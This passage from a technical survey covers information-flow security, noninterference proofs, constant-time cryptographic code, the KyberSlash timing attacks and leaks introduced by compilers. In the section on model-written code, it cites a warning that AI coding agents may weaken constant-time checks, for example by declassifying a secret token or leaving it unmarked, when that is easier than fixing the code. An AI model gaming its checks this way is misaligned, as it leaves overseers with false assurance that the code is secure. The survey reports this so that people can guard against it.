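  s := s + m[i];    s' := s' + m'[i'];
  i := i + 1;       i' := i' + 1;
}
out := s - h;  out' := s' - h';
assert out == out';
```

The invariant holds at the start because both differences are 0. Each pass preserves the invariant because it adds the same element to `s` and `s'`. Both copies leave the loop together, since i = i' and n = n', and the assertion follows. The proof doesn't use the value of the sum, so it would also work if line 3 added some complicated function of `m[i]`. If line 4 were `out := s`, the proof would fail, and the runs with n = 0, h = 1 and h' = 2 would show the leak.

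The choice of composition matters a great deal in practice. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) quotes Terauchi and Aiken, who tried plain self-composition and found that the automatic tools of the time could not verify many realistic programs efficiently, or at all. Lock step helps only if the copies do similar things at similar times. If a loop runs h times, for instance, one copy finishes before the other. *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) presents an algorithm that searches for a suitable alignment and can change it partway through the program. (Tools that check cryptographic code for leaks through time use the same constructions, as Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026) explain in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*.)

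### Implicit flows and leaks through termination

A program can copy a secret without ever assigning it to anything:

```
if h == 1 { out := 1; } else { out := 0; }
```

Information here flows from h to `out` through the choice of branch, which is called an implicit flow. Self-composition catches it, but so does a much cheaper method that goes back to Denning and Denning in 1977. A type checker labels every variable public or secret and enforces two rules:

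- An expression that mentions a secret variable is secret, and the program may not assign it to a public variable.
- Inside a branch or loop whose condition is secret, the program may not assign to public variables at all, or produce public output.

The second rule rejects the program above. The checks are fast and need no invariants, but they also reject some secure programs. They would reject the four-line sum because `s - h` contains secret variables, even though its value does not depend on `h`.

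The rules miss leaks through termination. They accept `while h == 1 { skip }; out := 0`, because the loop assigns nothing and the assignment to `out` comes after it. But an observer who sees the program finish learns that `h` is not 1. These checkers guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference, which ignores whatever an observer learns from whether the program finishes. Researchers often defended the omission by saying that termination leaks at most one bit per run.

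Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this is false for programs that produce output as they run:

```
for i = 0 to maxNat {
  output i;
  if i == secret { while true do skip }
}
```

The program counts upwards, printing each number, and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number it prints is the secret. It passes the checks because the branch with a secret condition outputs nothing. Three tools built on the Denning rules, including the SPARK Examiner, would accept it. Crashing instead of looping would also reveal the secret.

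Askarov and colleagues also proved that a program satisfying termination-insensitive noninterference cannot reliably reveal a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length, so no such program can do much better than this brute-force search. At a million numbers a second, the program above would reveal any 32-bit secret within about 72 minutes, but a random 128-bit key would typically take more than 10^24 years. The omission is therefore tolerable for long random keys but serious for PINs, ages or diagnoses.

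A proof of total correctness closes this channel by showing that the program terminates for every value of the secret. This is another reason to require termination even without a time bound, though the program's running time can still depend on the secret.

### The refinement problem

Functional correctness proofs are often proofs of refinement. They show that the implementation does only what the specification allows. One might expect a secure specification to guarantee a secure implementation, but it doesn't. A variant of an example from Clarkson and Schneider shows why, again with a secret bit h:

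1. The specification allows the program to output 0 or 1, whatever h is.
2. The specification is secure in the sense that the possible outputs are the same for both values of h.
3. An implementation refines the specification if every run of the implementation is one that the specification allows.
4. The implementation `out := h` outputs 0 when h is 0 and 1 when h is 1, and the specification allows both runs.
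5. The implementation therefore refines a secure specification, and it outputs the secret.

The steps are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 2 or 3. In premise 2, the specification's freedom is a choice made afresh in each run, like a coin toss, that reveals nothing about h. In premise 3, it is a choice left to the implementer, who may settle it in any way, including by consulting h. Ordinary contracts leave the choice to the implementer, so a weak contract should not count as secure just because it permits harmless results.

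`Find`, the method that may return any negative number when `key` is absent, has exactly this gap. Suppose the array holds customers' PINs, and the public may ask whether a given PIN is in use. This ending for the method, which runs after an ordinary search has failed, meets the contract:

```
if a.Length > 0 && a[0] >= 0 { return -1 - a[0]; }
return -1;
```

If the first PIN is 4071, every failed search returns −4072. The method always terminates, changes nothing in memory and never returns a wrong answer.

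The number of results a contract allows limits how much a call can leak in this way. Suppose that for some public input, the contract allows k different results, counting every result it allows for at least one value of the secret. An implementation can at most sort the possible secrets into k groups and return a different result for each. If there are N equally likely secrets, an attacker who sees the result can guess the secret with probability at most k/N, up from 1/N. An increase by a factor of k is a leak of log2 k bits, so m calls can leak at most m × log2 k bits.

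| Contract | Results allowed, k | Most a call can leak |
|---|---|---|
| `Contains` on a public array | 1 | 0 bits |
| `Contains` on a secret array | 2 | 1 bit |
| `Find` when the key is known to be absent, 32-bit result | 2^31 | 31 bits |
| The same with unbounded integers | No limit | The whole array |
| `Contains` that may reorder a million distinct elements | 1,000,000! | About 18.5 million bits |

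In the last row, the order of the array's elements alone can carry more than two megabytes of other data to an attacker who can read the array afterwards. The bound covers only what the contract counts as output, so it does not limit leaks through log files or running time.

### Repairs, and what they cost

The simplest repair is to strengthen the contract. If `Find` must return −1 when the key is absent, a failed search has only one possible result and reveals only that the key is absent.

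Another repair is to choose a security property that survives refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves subset-closed hyperproperties, meaning those where if a program satisfies one, so does any program with only some of its runs. All k-safety hyperproperties are subset-closed. One of them, observational determinism, requires that any two runs that look the same to a public observer at the start continue to look the same. The specification that allows 0 or 1 violates this requirement because it permits two different outputs for the same public input, so the flaw is visible in the specification before anyone writes the implementation.

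Observational determinism also forbids harmless randomness. A program that outputs `h xor coin`, where `coin` is a fair random bit that nobody else sees, reveals nothing about `h`, but its output varies from run to run. Generalized noninterference permits such programs. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) states it as the requirement that for any two runs there is a third with the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. This property is not k-safety for any k, because a violation consists of a missing run, and no finite set of runs can rule out another.

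Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed either. Replacing the coin with the constant 0 refines the program, but the refined program outputs h. Generalized noninterference also ignores probabilities, so a program whose coin came up 0 in 99% of runs would still satisfy it.

A proof about the final code avoids the problem, since no refinement step follows it. Self-composition can provide such a proof for 2-safety properties. *Hyper Hoare Logic* describes a program logic that can both prove and disprove generalized noninterference. A disproof lets a tool report a leak without raising false alarms.

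### The seL4 information-flow proof

The refinement problem arose for the seL4 kernel, whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code refines an abstract specification. The talk abstract *Above and Beyond* acknowledges that this proof did not rule out insecure behavior in the specification itself.

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) then proved a form of intransitive noninterference, an information-flow property, for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. They divided the system into partitions, with a policy stating which partitions may send information to which others. Such a policy can require information to pass through an intermediate partition. For example, a partition with secret files may send data to an encryption program, which may send data to the network, but the first partition may not send anything to the network directly. Goguen and Meseguer had already designed their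 definition to allow such policies.

The proof excludes nondeterminism wherever a partition could observe it. Refinement then preserves the property, so Murray and colleagues could prove it for the abstract specification and carry it over to the C code using the existing refinement proof. But the specification had left some choices open, including which thread runs next, so they had to settle these in the specification and change the kernel's scheduler to run partitions on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the times at which a partition ran could have leaked information to it about another partition.

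The theorem assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware are correct. It covers only systems that disable device interrupts, so drivers must poll their devices. It also excludes timing channels, such as a partition timing its own memory accesses after another partition has used the cache. Within those limits, it is much stronger than a proof about a model of a kernel, because an error in the C code cannot invalidate it.

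### Concurrent objects that leak

Linearizability is a form of refinement, so it has the same weakness. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, demonstrate this with three threads that share a stack:

```
thread 1            thread 2            thread 3
push(0)             push(1)             wait for both pushes
low1 := pop()       low2 := pop()       push(2)

high := secret bit
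```

They ask whether a scheduler, which decides when each thread runs, can force `low1` to equal `high`. With an atomic stack, it cannot. If both pops happen before `push(2)`, their results are fixed before the program reads the secret. If either pop happens after `push(2)`, the pops return 1 and 2, so neither matches a secret of 0.

With a published linearizable stack, which keeps its elements in an array, the scheduler can do it:

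1. It runs `push(0)` and then `push(1)`.
2. It lets both pops read where the top of the stack is, and pauses them.
3. It runs thread 3, which pushes 2 and reads the secret. The paused pops will start searching below the 2, so they won't find it.
4. If the secret is 1, it resumes thread 1 first, and `low1` becomes 1. If the secret is 0, it resumes thread 2 first, which takes the 1 and leaves 0 for `low1`.

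Every one of these runs is linearizable, with both pops placed before `push(2)`. The problem is that the order of the pops isn't fixed until after the program has read the secret. The example is somewhat artificial, because the scheduler's choices must already depend on the secret. Such a scheduler could also reveal the secret through an atomic stack, by choosing which thread gets the 2. But the example proves that replacing an atomic object with a linearizable one can invalidate a hyperproperty of the program that uses it.

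Strong linearizability fixes this by requiring the one-at-a-time order of operations to grow only at the end as a run continues, so later events cannot change the earlier part of the order. In the example, `push(2)` has a place in the order by the time it returns, so any pop that comes before it must already have its place too. Thread 3 reads the secret only after that. Attiya and Enea prove that strong linearizability preserves hyperproperties in general.

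Strong linearizability often takes substantial resources or is impossible to achieve. Herlihy and Wing's queue, in which later events decide the order of two additions, is not strongly linearizable. *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, 2025) proves that four or more processes cannot share any lock-free strongly linearizable queue built only from reads, writes, swaps and similar instructions, although ordinary linearizable queues built from them exist. Compare-and-swap can make any object strongly linearizable, but it is a more resource-intensive instruction.

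A thread can also learn more than the specification allows from the memory it reads during an operation. *Non-Leaking Concurrent Objects* (Attiya, Oshman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an auction that stores the highest bid in a shared object. The specification lets a reader learn only the current maximum, but an implementation may leave losing bids in memory that other bidders' code reads. The paper requires that a thread learn nothing about other threads' operations from the implementation that it could not infer from the specification alone. It constructs an object that meets this requirement for bids up to a fixed limit. Without a limit, it proves that no wait-free version exists if each underlying memory cell has finitely many states.

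### Password checks and declassification

Strict noninterference forbids many useful programs. Any correct password check violates it, because two runs with the same guess but different secret passwords can give different answers. Auctions and `Contains` on a secret array also violate it, since an auction has to announce a winner and `Contains` has to reveal whether the key is there.

The usual reply is to state what the program may release, which is called declassification. Askarov, Barthe and colleagues, in *Report on safe information release*, consider it essential for any practical use of information-flow security. One way to express it is to add a condition to the two-run formula. For a password check, only runs that agree on whether the guess is right have to give the same output:

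```
for all runs t1 and t2:
    guess(t1) = guess(t2)
    and  (guess(t1) == password(t1)) = (guess(t2) == password(t2))
    implies  public_outputs(t1) = public_outputs(t2)
```

This is still a property of pairs of runs, so self-composition can prove it. A similar condition could let `Find` reveal only whether the key occurs and, if so, where. The version that reveals the first PIN would violate this condition, because two arrays that both lack the key but begin with different PINs produce different results.

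The difficulty is deciding what to release. Measuring the release in bits is not enough. A method that returns `guess == pin` and one that returns `guess < pin` each reveal at most one bit per call, but an attacker trying to find a random four-digit PIN needs about 5,000 guesses on average with the first and at most 14 with the second, using binary search.

A policy may also need to prevent attackers from influencing what the program releases. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) relates one such condition to 4-safety. Checking this condition takes four runs, one for each combination of two secret values and two attacker inputs.

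Even the equality test reveals the PIN to someone who can call it 10,000 times. Preventing this requires a limit on wrong guesses, which is an ordinary trace property that a functional contract can specify.

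## Timing side channels and constant-time code

A token of 16 random bytes has 256^16 possible values, about 3 × 10^38, so it should not need a limit on wrong guesses if a rejection reveals only that the guess was wrong. But if the check takes longer when more of the guess is right, an attacker may need only a few thousand guesses. Security researchers call this timing difference a side channel, a way for information to escape other than through a program's outputs.

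### Comparing a token byte by byte

In Dafny, where `bv8` is the type of a single byte, the check could have this contract:

```
method Equal(guess: array<bv8>, token: array<bv8>) returns (same: bool)
  requires guess.Length == token.Length
  ensures same <==> forall j :: 0 <= j < token.Length ==> guess[j] == token[j]
```

Here are two bodies for it, without their loop invariants:

```
// early exit
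var i := 0;
while i < token.Length {
  if guess[i] != token[i] { return false; }
  i := i + 1;
}
return true;

// no early exit
var i := 0;
var diff: bv8 := 0;
while i < token.Length {
  diff := diff | (guess[i] ^ token[i]);
  i := i + 1;
}
return diff == 0;
```

The operator `^` gives 0 exactly when two bytes are equal, and `|` collects every bit in which any pair differs. Both bodies meet the contract, which is strong, so they return the same answer for every input. But the early-exit version stops at the first wrong byte. If the token begins with the bytes 9C 41 07 in hexadecimal, it behaves like this:

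```
guess              bytes compared
00 00 00 ...             1
9C 00 00 ...             2
9C 41 00 ...             3
```

An attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest to reject, and moves on to the next byte. A token of n bytes takes at most 256 × n guesses with timing and up to 256^n without it. For 16 bytes, timing reduces the maximum to 4,096. The version without an early exit always compares n bytes, so its running time doesn't depend on where the first wrong byte is.

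One extra comparison takes so little time that the attacker has to repeat each guess and average the results, and network delays can hide the difference altogether. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page on observable timing discrepancies lists 401 vulnerabilities. In one GCVE record from 2026, a login service used an early-exit comparison to check a secret code. The record describes account takeover as a theoretical risk, because the attacker would also need to intercept a single-use authorization code and take enough measurements to overcome the network noise.

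### Leakage models and the constant-time policy

To rule out such leaks, a specification has to state what the attacker can observe. A leakage model lists these observations for each step of a program. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, define three kinds:

- the outcome of every branch and loop condition;
- the address of every memory access;
- the sizes of the operands of instructions, such as division, whose duration depends on them.

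The constant-time policy is noninterference with these observations in place of the program's outputs. Let leakage(t) be the list of everything the attacker observes in run t. The policy requires:

```
for all runs t1 and t2:
    public_inputs(t1) = public_inputs(t2)
    and  public_outputs(t1) = public_outputs(t2)
    implies  leakage(t1) = leakage(t2)
```

Suppose the guess is 9C 00. If the token is 9C 41, the early-exit version finds a match at the first byte and a mismatch at the second. If the token is 9D 41, it finds a mismatch at the first byte. Both runs return false, but they take different branches, so the program violates the policy. Without the early exit, both runs take the same branches and read the same addresses.

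The condition on public outputs allows a program to leak information that those outputs will reveal anyway. Almeida and colleagues give the example of a decryption function in the NaCl library that returns early if a message is not authentic. The result already tells the caller that the message was rejected, so the shorter running time reveals nothing new. The policy does not restrict the outputs themselves, so a program that returns the secret key can still be constant-time.

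Leakage models have changed as attackers learned to observe more. Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, traces their history, including these three:

| Leakage model | What the attacker is assumed to see | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter (2004–2005) | Branches | Cache timing revealed addresses |
| Traditional constant-time (2004–2006) | Branches and addresses | Some instructions vary in duration, and compilers can add branches |
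| Intel's scatter-gather (2005) | Branches, and which cache line each access uses | Timing revealed accesses within a line |

A cache keeps recently used memory close to the processor, in blocks called lines. Many implementations of the AES cipher looked up table values at positions that depended on the key. An attacker running on the same processor could fill the cache with its own data, let the cipher run, and time its own reads to find out which lines the cipher had replaced. Intel's model allowed secret-dependent lookups within a single line, until the CacheBleed attack used them to recover RSA keys. Brumley concludes that attackers have eventually exploited every relaxation of the traditional model.

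These models usually cover only the cryptographic algorithm, but the surrounding software also handles secrets. Brumley found that both OpenSSL and BoringSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries, leak information when they load private keys of varying length. The signal was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL, although its stated threat model is stricter.

### Why "constant-time" does not mean constant duration

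The constant-time policy requires only that secrets not affect the listed observations. A constant-time program may take longer on a longer message, because the length is usually public. Its duration can also vary between identical runs, depending on what is in the cache and what else the machine is doing.

Equal durations aren't enough to satisfy the policy either. If both sides of a branch on a secret take ten cycles but read different addresses, an attacker may be able to tell from the cache which side ran.

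Even a program that satisfies the policy can have a running time that depends on its secrets. *SILENT* (2025), a paper on the statistics of timing measurements, cites the Hertzbleed attack as an example. Many processors adjust their clock speed according to their power consumption, which in turn depends on the data they process. (Speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed, is another source of such leaks.)

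Almeida and colleagues argue that the strict constant-time policy is easier to check automatically than looser policies that directly bound the variation in running time. For the strict policy, a tool only has to show that certain values are equal in two runs, without working out how long any instruction takes. Proving a bound on the variation would require a detailed model of each processor.

### Secret types

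One way to check the policy is to give secrets their own types. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes how HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library written in the language F\*, does this for integers. Integers are secret by default. The library defines no division, remainder or comparison for secret integers, and they cannot be used as array indexes. Public integers have separate types that allow all of these operations. Turning a secret integer into a public one requires a call to `declassify`, and a reviewer should check every such call.

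The early-exit comparison fails this check because `guess[i] != token[i]` compares a secret. The `diff == 0` test in the other version also fails, so the programmer has to compute its result with arithmetic. If `diff` is a 32-bit number from 0 to 255, `(diff - 1) >> 31` gives 1 for equal arrays and 0 otherwise, using the same wraparound as the FrodoKEM array comparison. The program can then declassify this single bit.

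Type checking is fast, covers every path and needs no loop invariants. Bernstein and colleagues note that it doesn't require a language as elaborate as F\* and would work in Rust or Java. But the check relies on the programmer's labels and the library's choice of permitted operations being correct. If the library permits an operation whose duration depends on its operands, the type checker will accept it.

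Constant-time code can be considerably slower. A program would normally copy 20 bytes from a secret position in a 256-byte array by reading directly from that position. The constant-time version from Almeida and colleagues goes through all 5,120 combinations of source and destination bytes and uses masks to discard the unwanted ones.

### Product programs

Secret types reject some secure programs, as the Denning rules do. Product programs are more precise. Almeida and colleagues run the two copies in lock step and add an assertion before each step that leaks something. For the early-exit comparison, the main assertions are:

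```
assert (i < n) == (i' < n');                                  // loop condition
assert i == i';                                               // addresses
assert (guess[i] != token[i]) == (guess'[i'] != token'[i']);  // branch: fails
```

Without the early exit, the last assertion disappears, and the invariant `i == i'` is enough to prove the other two when n and n' are equal.

Lock step suits the constant-time policy better than it suits general noninterference. If the copies take different branches, the program has already violated the policy, except where public outputs excuse the difference. The product therefore needs only as many paths as the original program, and a tool can usually find the loop invariants itself, since they are equalities between variables and their copies. Almeida and colleagues proved in Coq, for a small language, that a program without public outputs satisfies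 the policy if and only if its product never fails an assertion. (The theorem covers only programs that pass their own assertions.)

Their tool, ct-verif, analyzes programs in LLVM, an intermediate language used by many compilers, after most optimizations have run. For NaCl's SHA-512 block function, which is about 20,000 lines long in the form ct-verif checks, the tool took 39 seconds to build the product program and 4 seconds to verify it. ct-verif checks branches and addresses but not the operands of divisions, although the theory allows for them.

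Cai, Song and Chen (2024), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations*, reduce the work by first running a taint analysis, which tracks the variables that secrets could influence. This analysis can raise false alarms. For example, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher stores its secret key in positions 0 to 11 of an array and public values in positions 12 to 15. A simple taint analysis treats the whole array as secret and flags a branch on position 12. Cai and colleagues use more precise checks only for cases like this. Their tool gave a definite result for all 87 implementations they tested and found new leaks in open-source libraries, but its model also omits variable-time division.

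Fully automatic checking still covers only part of a typical library. Zhang and Barthe report in *CT-LLVM* that their tool could soundly analyze 36% of library functions on average and that it proved 61% of those constant-time.

### KyberSlash

Leaving division out of a leakage model can be a serious mistake. Kyber, which the US standards agency NIST has standardized as ML-KEM, lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public network. It is designed to resist quantum computers. Its official reference code avoided branches and addresses that depend on secrets, but it divided secret values by 3329. For each number t from 0 to 3328 in a decrypted message, it computed one bit:

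```
bit := ((2*t + 1664) / 3329) & 1
```

Compilers often replace division by a constant with multiplication and a shift. But Bernstein and colleagues found that gcc, a common C compiler, generally keeps the division when set to minimize program size, as is common for embedded devices. On an Arm Cortex-M4 processor, dividing by 3329 takes 3 cycles for numerators from 1 to 2,047 and 5 cycles from 2,048 to 32,767. The division therefore takes two cycles longer when t is at least 192. On the Cortex-A7 in a Raspberry Pi 2, gcc instead calls a division subroutine, which takes 20 cycles longer when t is at least 833.

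To exploit this, an attacker sends specially chosen ciphertexts and times how long the device takes to process them. One choice makes a particular t equal to 208 − 72s, modulo 3329, where s is one of the small numbers that make up the private key:

```
s            -3     -2     -1      0      1      2       3
t           424    352    280    208    136     64    3321
Cortex-A7  fast   fast   fast   fast   fast   fast    slow
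```

A slow response means that s is 3. Using 107 instead of 72 makes the response slow when s is 2 or 3, and other multipliers identify the remaining values. The attacker repeats this for all 512 numbers in the key of Kyber's smallest version.

This leak is KyberSlash1. KyberSlash2 comes from similar divisions in the code that compresses ciphertexts. A device that receives a ciphertext decrypts it, encrypts the result again and checks that the two ciphertexts match. The duration of the second encryption reveals information about the decrypted message and, for suitably chosen ciphertexts, about the key. Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated both attacks:

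| Target | Leak | How they measured time | Ciphertexts processed | Time to recover the key | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A7 | KyberSlash1 | Separate process on the device | Up to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 hours | 10 of 10 |
| Cortex-M4 | KyberSlash2 | Cycle counter on the device | 6,144 | About 4 minutes | 10 of 10 |
| Cortex-M4 | KyberSlash2 | Second device, connected by wires | 24,576 | About 20 minutes | 10 of 10 |
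| Cortex-A55, a phone processor | KyberSlash2 | Cycle counts on the device | 36.9 million | Not reported | 1 of 1 |

The test with a second device shows that an attacker does not always need to run code on the target. However, a direct wired connection has far less noise than the internet.

According to Bernstein and colleagues, Tamvada, Bhargavan and Kiefer were the first to notice KyberSlash, while writing a formally verified version of Kyber in Rust. Before proving the code correct, they translated it into F\* and checked it with secret types. The type checker rejected the division behind KyberSlash1. The division gave the right quotient, so a proof of functional correctness would not have exposed the problem. Neither would a constant-time check that covered only branches and addresses.

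The same team missed KyberSlash2, which Ravi and Kannwischer announced on December 30, 2023. The team's leakage model handled division correctly, but they had labeled the output of the inner encryption step as public because ciphertexts normally travel over an open network. However, the ciphertext that a device recomputes during decryption must stay secret. Once the team corrected the label, the type checker flagged the KyberSlash2 division too.

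### Finding secret divisions after KyberSlash

Developers can also look for these divisions by running the compiled program. TIMECOP marks secrets as uninitialized memory and runs the program under Valgrind, a debugging tool that warns when a branch or address depends on uninitialized data. Valgrind did not check divisions, so Bernstein and colleagues wrote a patch to detect them. They checked more than 1,280 cryptographic implementations in 87 minutes. Their findings included divisions that depended on secrets in New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber, when gcc compiled it for small size. Such a test can miss leaks on paths it does not run, and its result holds only for the compiled program tested.

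| Check | Applies to | Branches and addresses | Division operands | Paths covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACL\*-style secret types | Source code | Yes | Yes | All |
| ct-verif | Optimized LLVM code | Yes | No | All |
| TIMECOP with standard Valgrind | Compiled program | Yes | No | Those that run |
| TIMECOP with patched Valgrind | Compiled program | Yes | Yes | Those that run |

The same kind of bug appeared again in January 2026. *ML-DSA implementation CVE CVE-2026-22705*, a forum thread started by Velvindron (2026), concerns a secret-dependent division in a Rust library for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. Arcieri, one of the library's maintainers, replied that the project had added an automatic check for divisions after KyberSlash, but the check had missed this one, possibly because of exceptions in its configuration. Valsorda wrote that he had recently reported a similar remainder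 operation in BoringSSL, which regularly runs Valgrind-based tests.

### Timing leaks in model-written code

Language models now write cryptographic code with functional proofs, but these proofs can't detect timing leaks either. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI coding agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, including an implementation of FrodoKEM. To check for timing leaks, the project also required the code to pass two tests for constant-time behavior, TIMECOP and dudect. The second measures many runs on different classes of input and tests whether their timings differ statistically.

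TIMECOP can find a secret-dependent branch whose effect on running time is too small to measure, while dudect can find a variable-time instruction that TIMECOP doesn't check for, provided its timing varies on the processor running the test. On a processor where division always takes the same time, dudect would not find KyberSlash, and TIMECOP could find it only with the patched Valgrind.

There is less evidence on how often models write code that leaks through timing. Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this in *CIPHER*. They gave seven models 150 cryptographic programming tasks in Python, some involving side channels. Each task had one version that encouraged insecure shortcuts, one that gave no security advice, and one that explicitly asked for good practice. Each model made five attempts per prompt, producing 2,250 programs. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the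 programs for 58 types of vulnerability, with 86% accuracy on a sample that experts also reviewed.

Asking for secure code reduced some vulnerabilities but did not reliably eliminate them. The study's two main measures, the share of programs with any vulnerability and the average number per program, combine timing leaks with other flaws such as hardcoded keys. The judge also read the programs rather than timing them. A reader can spot an early-exit comparison, but often can't tell whether a division will take variable time on a particular processor. To measure timing leaks directly, researchers could compile model-written code for several processors and run tests like TIMECOP and dudect on it.

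Even a good test can miss a leak if the agent writing the code controls the test's setup. *The Prover Is the Judge* warns that an agent will weaken the check if that is easier than improving the code. With secret types, it could call `declassify` on the token and keep the early exit. With TIMECOP, it could leave the token unmarked. People therefore need to decide which values are secret and review any change to those labels.

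## How compilers and speculative execution undo source-level proofs

Even when programmers have labeled every secret correctly, secret types check only the source code, while the processor runs the compiler's output. The compiler may replace arithmetic on a secret with a branch on that secret. This need not be a bug, because a compiler counts as correct if the compiled program gives the same results as the source, and the branch can give the same result as the arithmetic.

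CompCert's correctness theorem covers only a program's observable behavior. As Barthe, Blazy and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020), this means whether the program terminates and which external events it performs, such as calls to library functions. It does not include branch outcomes or memory addresses, so the theorem can hold even if the compiler adds leaks through them.

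### From a mask to a branch

Cryptographic code often has to choose between two values according to a secret bit b. Writing `if b == 1 { x := y; }` would leak b, so programmers use a mask:

```
mask := -b;                        // b = 0: all zeros    b = 1: all ones
x := (y & mask) | (x & ~mask);
```

If b is 1, the first half of the second line gives y and the other half gives 0, so x becomes y. If b is 0, x keeps its value. Both cases use the same instructions and addresses. But *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures* (Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, 2018) reports that version 5.0 of Clang, a widely used C compiler, turned these lines into the equivalent of `if (b) x = y` for 32-bit x86 processors.

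Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, traced how this happens in LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. A pass called InstCombine simplifies arithmetic by matching patterns. It recognizes that the mask expresses a choice and replaces it with a single `select` instruction. The part of the compiler that handles a particular processor then decides how to carry out the `select`:

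```
after InstCombine      x := select(b, y, x)

conditional move       read both values, keep one            no leak
branch                 if b = 0, skip the copy               leaks b through the branch
chosen address         pick the address of y or x, read it   leaks b through the address
```

All three set x correctly. On x86-64, LLVM sometimes uses a conditional move, which makes the choice without branching, but on RISC-V it can produce a branch.

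### The Kyber leak

In June 2024, Purnal (2024) reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that Clang had added a secret-dependent jump to the same reference code that KyberSlash2 affected. The function `poly_frommsg` turns each bit of a secret message into a number, 0 for a 0 and 1665 for a 1. The source does this with a mask, but Clang versions 15 to 18 detected the bit test and compiled it to a jump that skips the 1665 when the bit is 0.

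The leak appeared when Clang optimized for small size or at its first optimization level. At the second and third levels, the program contained both the branching code and a vectorized version, which processes several values at once. The vectorized version seemed to be what ran. On Purnal's laptop, a test that timed whole decryptions recovered a key for the smallest version of ML-KEM in about 10 minutes. The test ran on the same machine as the code it timed, so an attack over a network would probably take longer.

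The Kyber team quickly changed the function, but Bernstein asked in the same thread whether the repair would survive link-time optimization, which lets a compiler optimize across files. He preferred to combine the secret with a global variable that is always 0 but declared `volatile`, so the compiler must assume its value could change. When another developer used this trick in a slightly different place, Bernstein pointed out that a compiler could still save an instruction by branching. *FreeSBee* (2026) cites Pornin's argument that such techniques keep failing as compilers analyze programs more deeply.

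### How often compilers add leaks

Schneider and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using GCC versions 5 to 13, LLVM versions 5 to 18 and up to seven optimization levels. Each of their 44,604 experiments tested one cryptographic algorithm in one compiled library.

The researchers ran each program in an emulator that could imitate all six architectures, and fixed the random numbers and other inputs so that only the secret key changed between runs. For each experiment they recorded eight runs and compared the branches and memory addresses, so any difference had to come from the key. To separate the compilers' effects from programmers' mistakes, they filtered out leaks already present in the source.

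Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled successfully, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory address that did. Five of the eight libraries were affected. These rates do not estimate how many programs in everyday use leak, because they average over many combinations that few people use, and leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on mainstream processors. But they also occurred on mainstream processors. On x86-64, for example, LLVM 15 used a conditional move to choose an address in BearSSL code that supports RSA.

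HACL\* was affected even though its developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. The library's code for key exchange and signatures on the P-256 elliptic curve calls a function that uses masks to choose between two numbers according to a secret condition. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86, LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced the masks with branches at every optimization level above zero. On two other architectures, LLVM made the memory address depend on the secret. The proof still held for the source code but did not extend to the compiled program.

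Newer versions of LLVM generally added more leaks, with a jump at version 12, when it began to convert masks to `select` more aggressively. Turning optimization off reduced leaks but did not eliminate them. With optimization off, GCC still compiled a 128-bit addition in the Botan library into code that skipped adding the carry when it was 0 on two architectures.

Programmers cannot reliably avoid the problem by copying code that works. Every compiler in the study preserved a mask in a widely used implementation of the Poly1305 algorithm, but a leak appeared when Schneider and colleagues moved the selection step into its own function.

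The method can find leaks but cannot show that a program has none. Eight runs may miss a branch that rarely changes, and fixing the random numbers hides leaks that depend on them. The study also left out the C standard library and variable-time instructions, so it would not have found KyberSlash. Some of the leaks it did find may be too small to exploit.

Analyzing the compiled program is safer than trusting the source, but analysis tools can hide leaks too. In *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) used the decompiler RetDec to convert the vulnerable Kyber binary into a form that ct-verif could read. RetDec replaced the secret-dependent branch with a conditional choice, so ct-verif correctly found no leak in the converted program. All five decompilers in the study removed at least some kinds of leak. The team then modified RetDec to avoid this.

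### Compilers that preserve constant-time

Instead of checking every binary, one can prove a theorem about the compiler:

```
for every safe program P and every choice of public inputs:
    P is constant-time  implies  compile(P) is constant-time
```

Compiler correctness proofs usually use a simulation, a relation between the states of the source program and those of the compiled program. The proof shows that whenever the source takes a step, the compiled program can take matching steps and reach a related state. Such a proof covers one run at a time, while the constant-time policy compares two runs.

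If the compiled program leaked exactly what the source leaks, it would preserve constant-time. Most optimizations fail this test, though, even harmless ones. For example, if a program reads `a[0]` twice, the compiler may keep the value and omit the second read. It is enough that the source's leakage determines the compiled program's leakage:

```
                        source leaks       compiled program leaks
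repeated read           a[0], a[0]         a[0]
masked choice, b = 0    nothing            branch: b is 0
masked choice, b = 1    nothing            branch: b is 1
```

For the repeated read, we can get the compiled program's leakage from the source's by deleting the repetition. So if two runs of the source leak the same things, the compiled runs do too. For the masked choice, the source leaks nothing in either case, but the compiled program leaks something different in each, so we cannot determine its leakage from the source's.

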